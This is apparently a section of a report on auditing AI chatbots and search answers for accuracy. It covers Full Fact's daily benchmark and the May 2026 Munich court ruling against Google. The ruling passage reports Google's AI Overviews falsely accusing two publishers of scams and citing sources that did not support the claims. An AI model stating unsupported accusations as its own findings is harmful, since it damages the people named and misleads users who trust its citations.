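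Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined change over time more directly in the first report from its AI benchmark. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

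Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results for the chatbots as a group. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave old figures as current or missed a change in policy. Several also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer can be true in England but false in Scotland, and a test with one short reference answer can't easily capture that difference.

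Asking the same questions daily also reveals inconsistency. Google's Overviews can change within seconds, so an audit that records one answer per question may get a good or bad one by luck. Ten weeks of daily questions produce up to 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but these cover only 22 questions, so the results are much better evidence of how stable a chatbot's answers are than of how accurate it is in general.

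Audits of products also go out of date quickly. According to Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, Google expanded the role of AI in Search in May 2026 and added a box for follow-up questions under every Overview. The Oumi and Washington University audits predate this change. The broadcasters tested a version of the Gemini app that is now several models old, so their 76% doesn't describe the current app.

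Benchmarks are better for comparing models, because every model gets the same questions under the same conditions. Audits cover the whole product, including the choice to search, the pages it finds and the links it shows. They can rarely show which of these caused an improvement, and the choice of topics and scoring strongly affects the result. The consumer group Which?, for example, scored answers to consumer questions for clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy. It gave AI Overviews 70% and Gemini 69%, close to the top score of 71%, which went to Perplexity. Gemini looks average in that test but far worse than its rivals in the broadcasters' study, which put much more weight on sourcing.

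### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, AI Overviews accused two related Munich publishing companies of running scams. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of their online shop. The Overview for that search began with "yes" and described dubious business practices, including subscription traps and frequent name changes. It also linked the publishers to unrelated companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning didn't mention either publisher.

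The publishers complained to Google on February 2, first by email and then through an online form. A search eight days later produced a similar Overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, but Google gave no binding promise that the old claims wouldn't return.

On May 28, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment, LG München I (2026), treats an AI Overview as Google's own statement. German courts had previously protected search engines that only list other people's pages, requiring them to act once someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges gave several reasons why this protection didn't apply:

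- The Overview answered the question in its own words and with its own structure.
- It made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google controls the system and can compare an Overview with its sources, whereas it can't investigate every website it lists.
- People can use a search engine without AI Overviews.
- The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites over claims that those websites had never made.

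Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse the person who makes it. An Overview is complete in itself, and it would be much less useful if people had to check every link. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated after the ruling that people can "dig deeper and verify". The audits weaken this defense because the links often don't support the text. In this case, someone who followed the first link would have found a warning about another company.

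Closer grounding might not have protected Google either. Some of the accusations, such as demanding payment from customers who had already paid, may have come from customer reviews. Because the Overview had restated the accusations as its own claims, Google had to show that they were true, and it couldn't. It submitted negative reviews as evidence, but the court held that anonymous reviews didn't establish that the accusations were true.

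The ruling left open whether Google must check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. The judges also rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector. The court didn't consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. The other concerned an accusation that didn't appear in the Overviews. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the court's theory of liability unusual.

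The decision is a temporary injunction and was not final when the court issued it. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal. A Google spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in quality and that the vast majority of Overviews are accurate (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Deutsche Welle with several news agencies).
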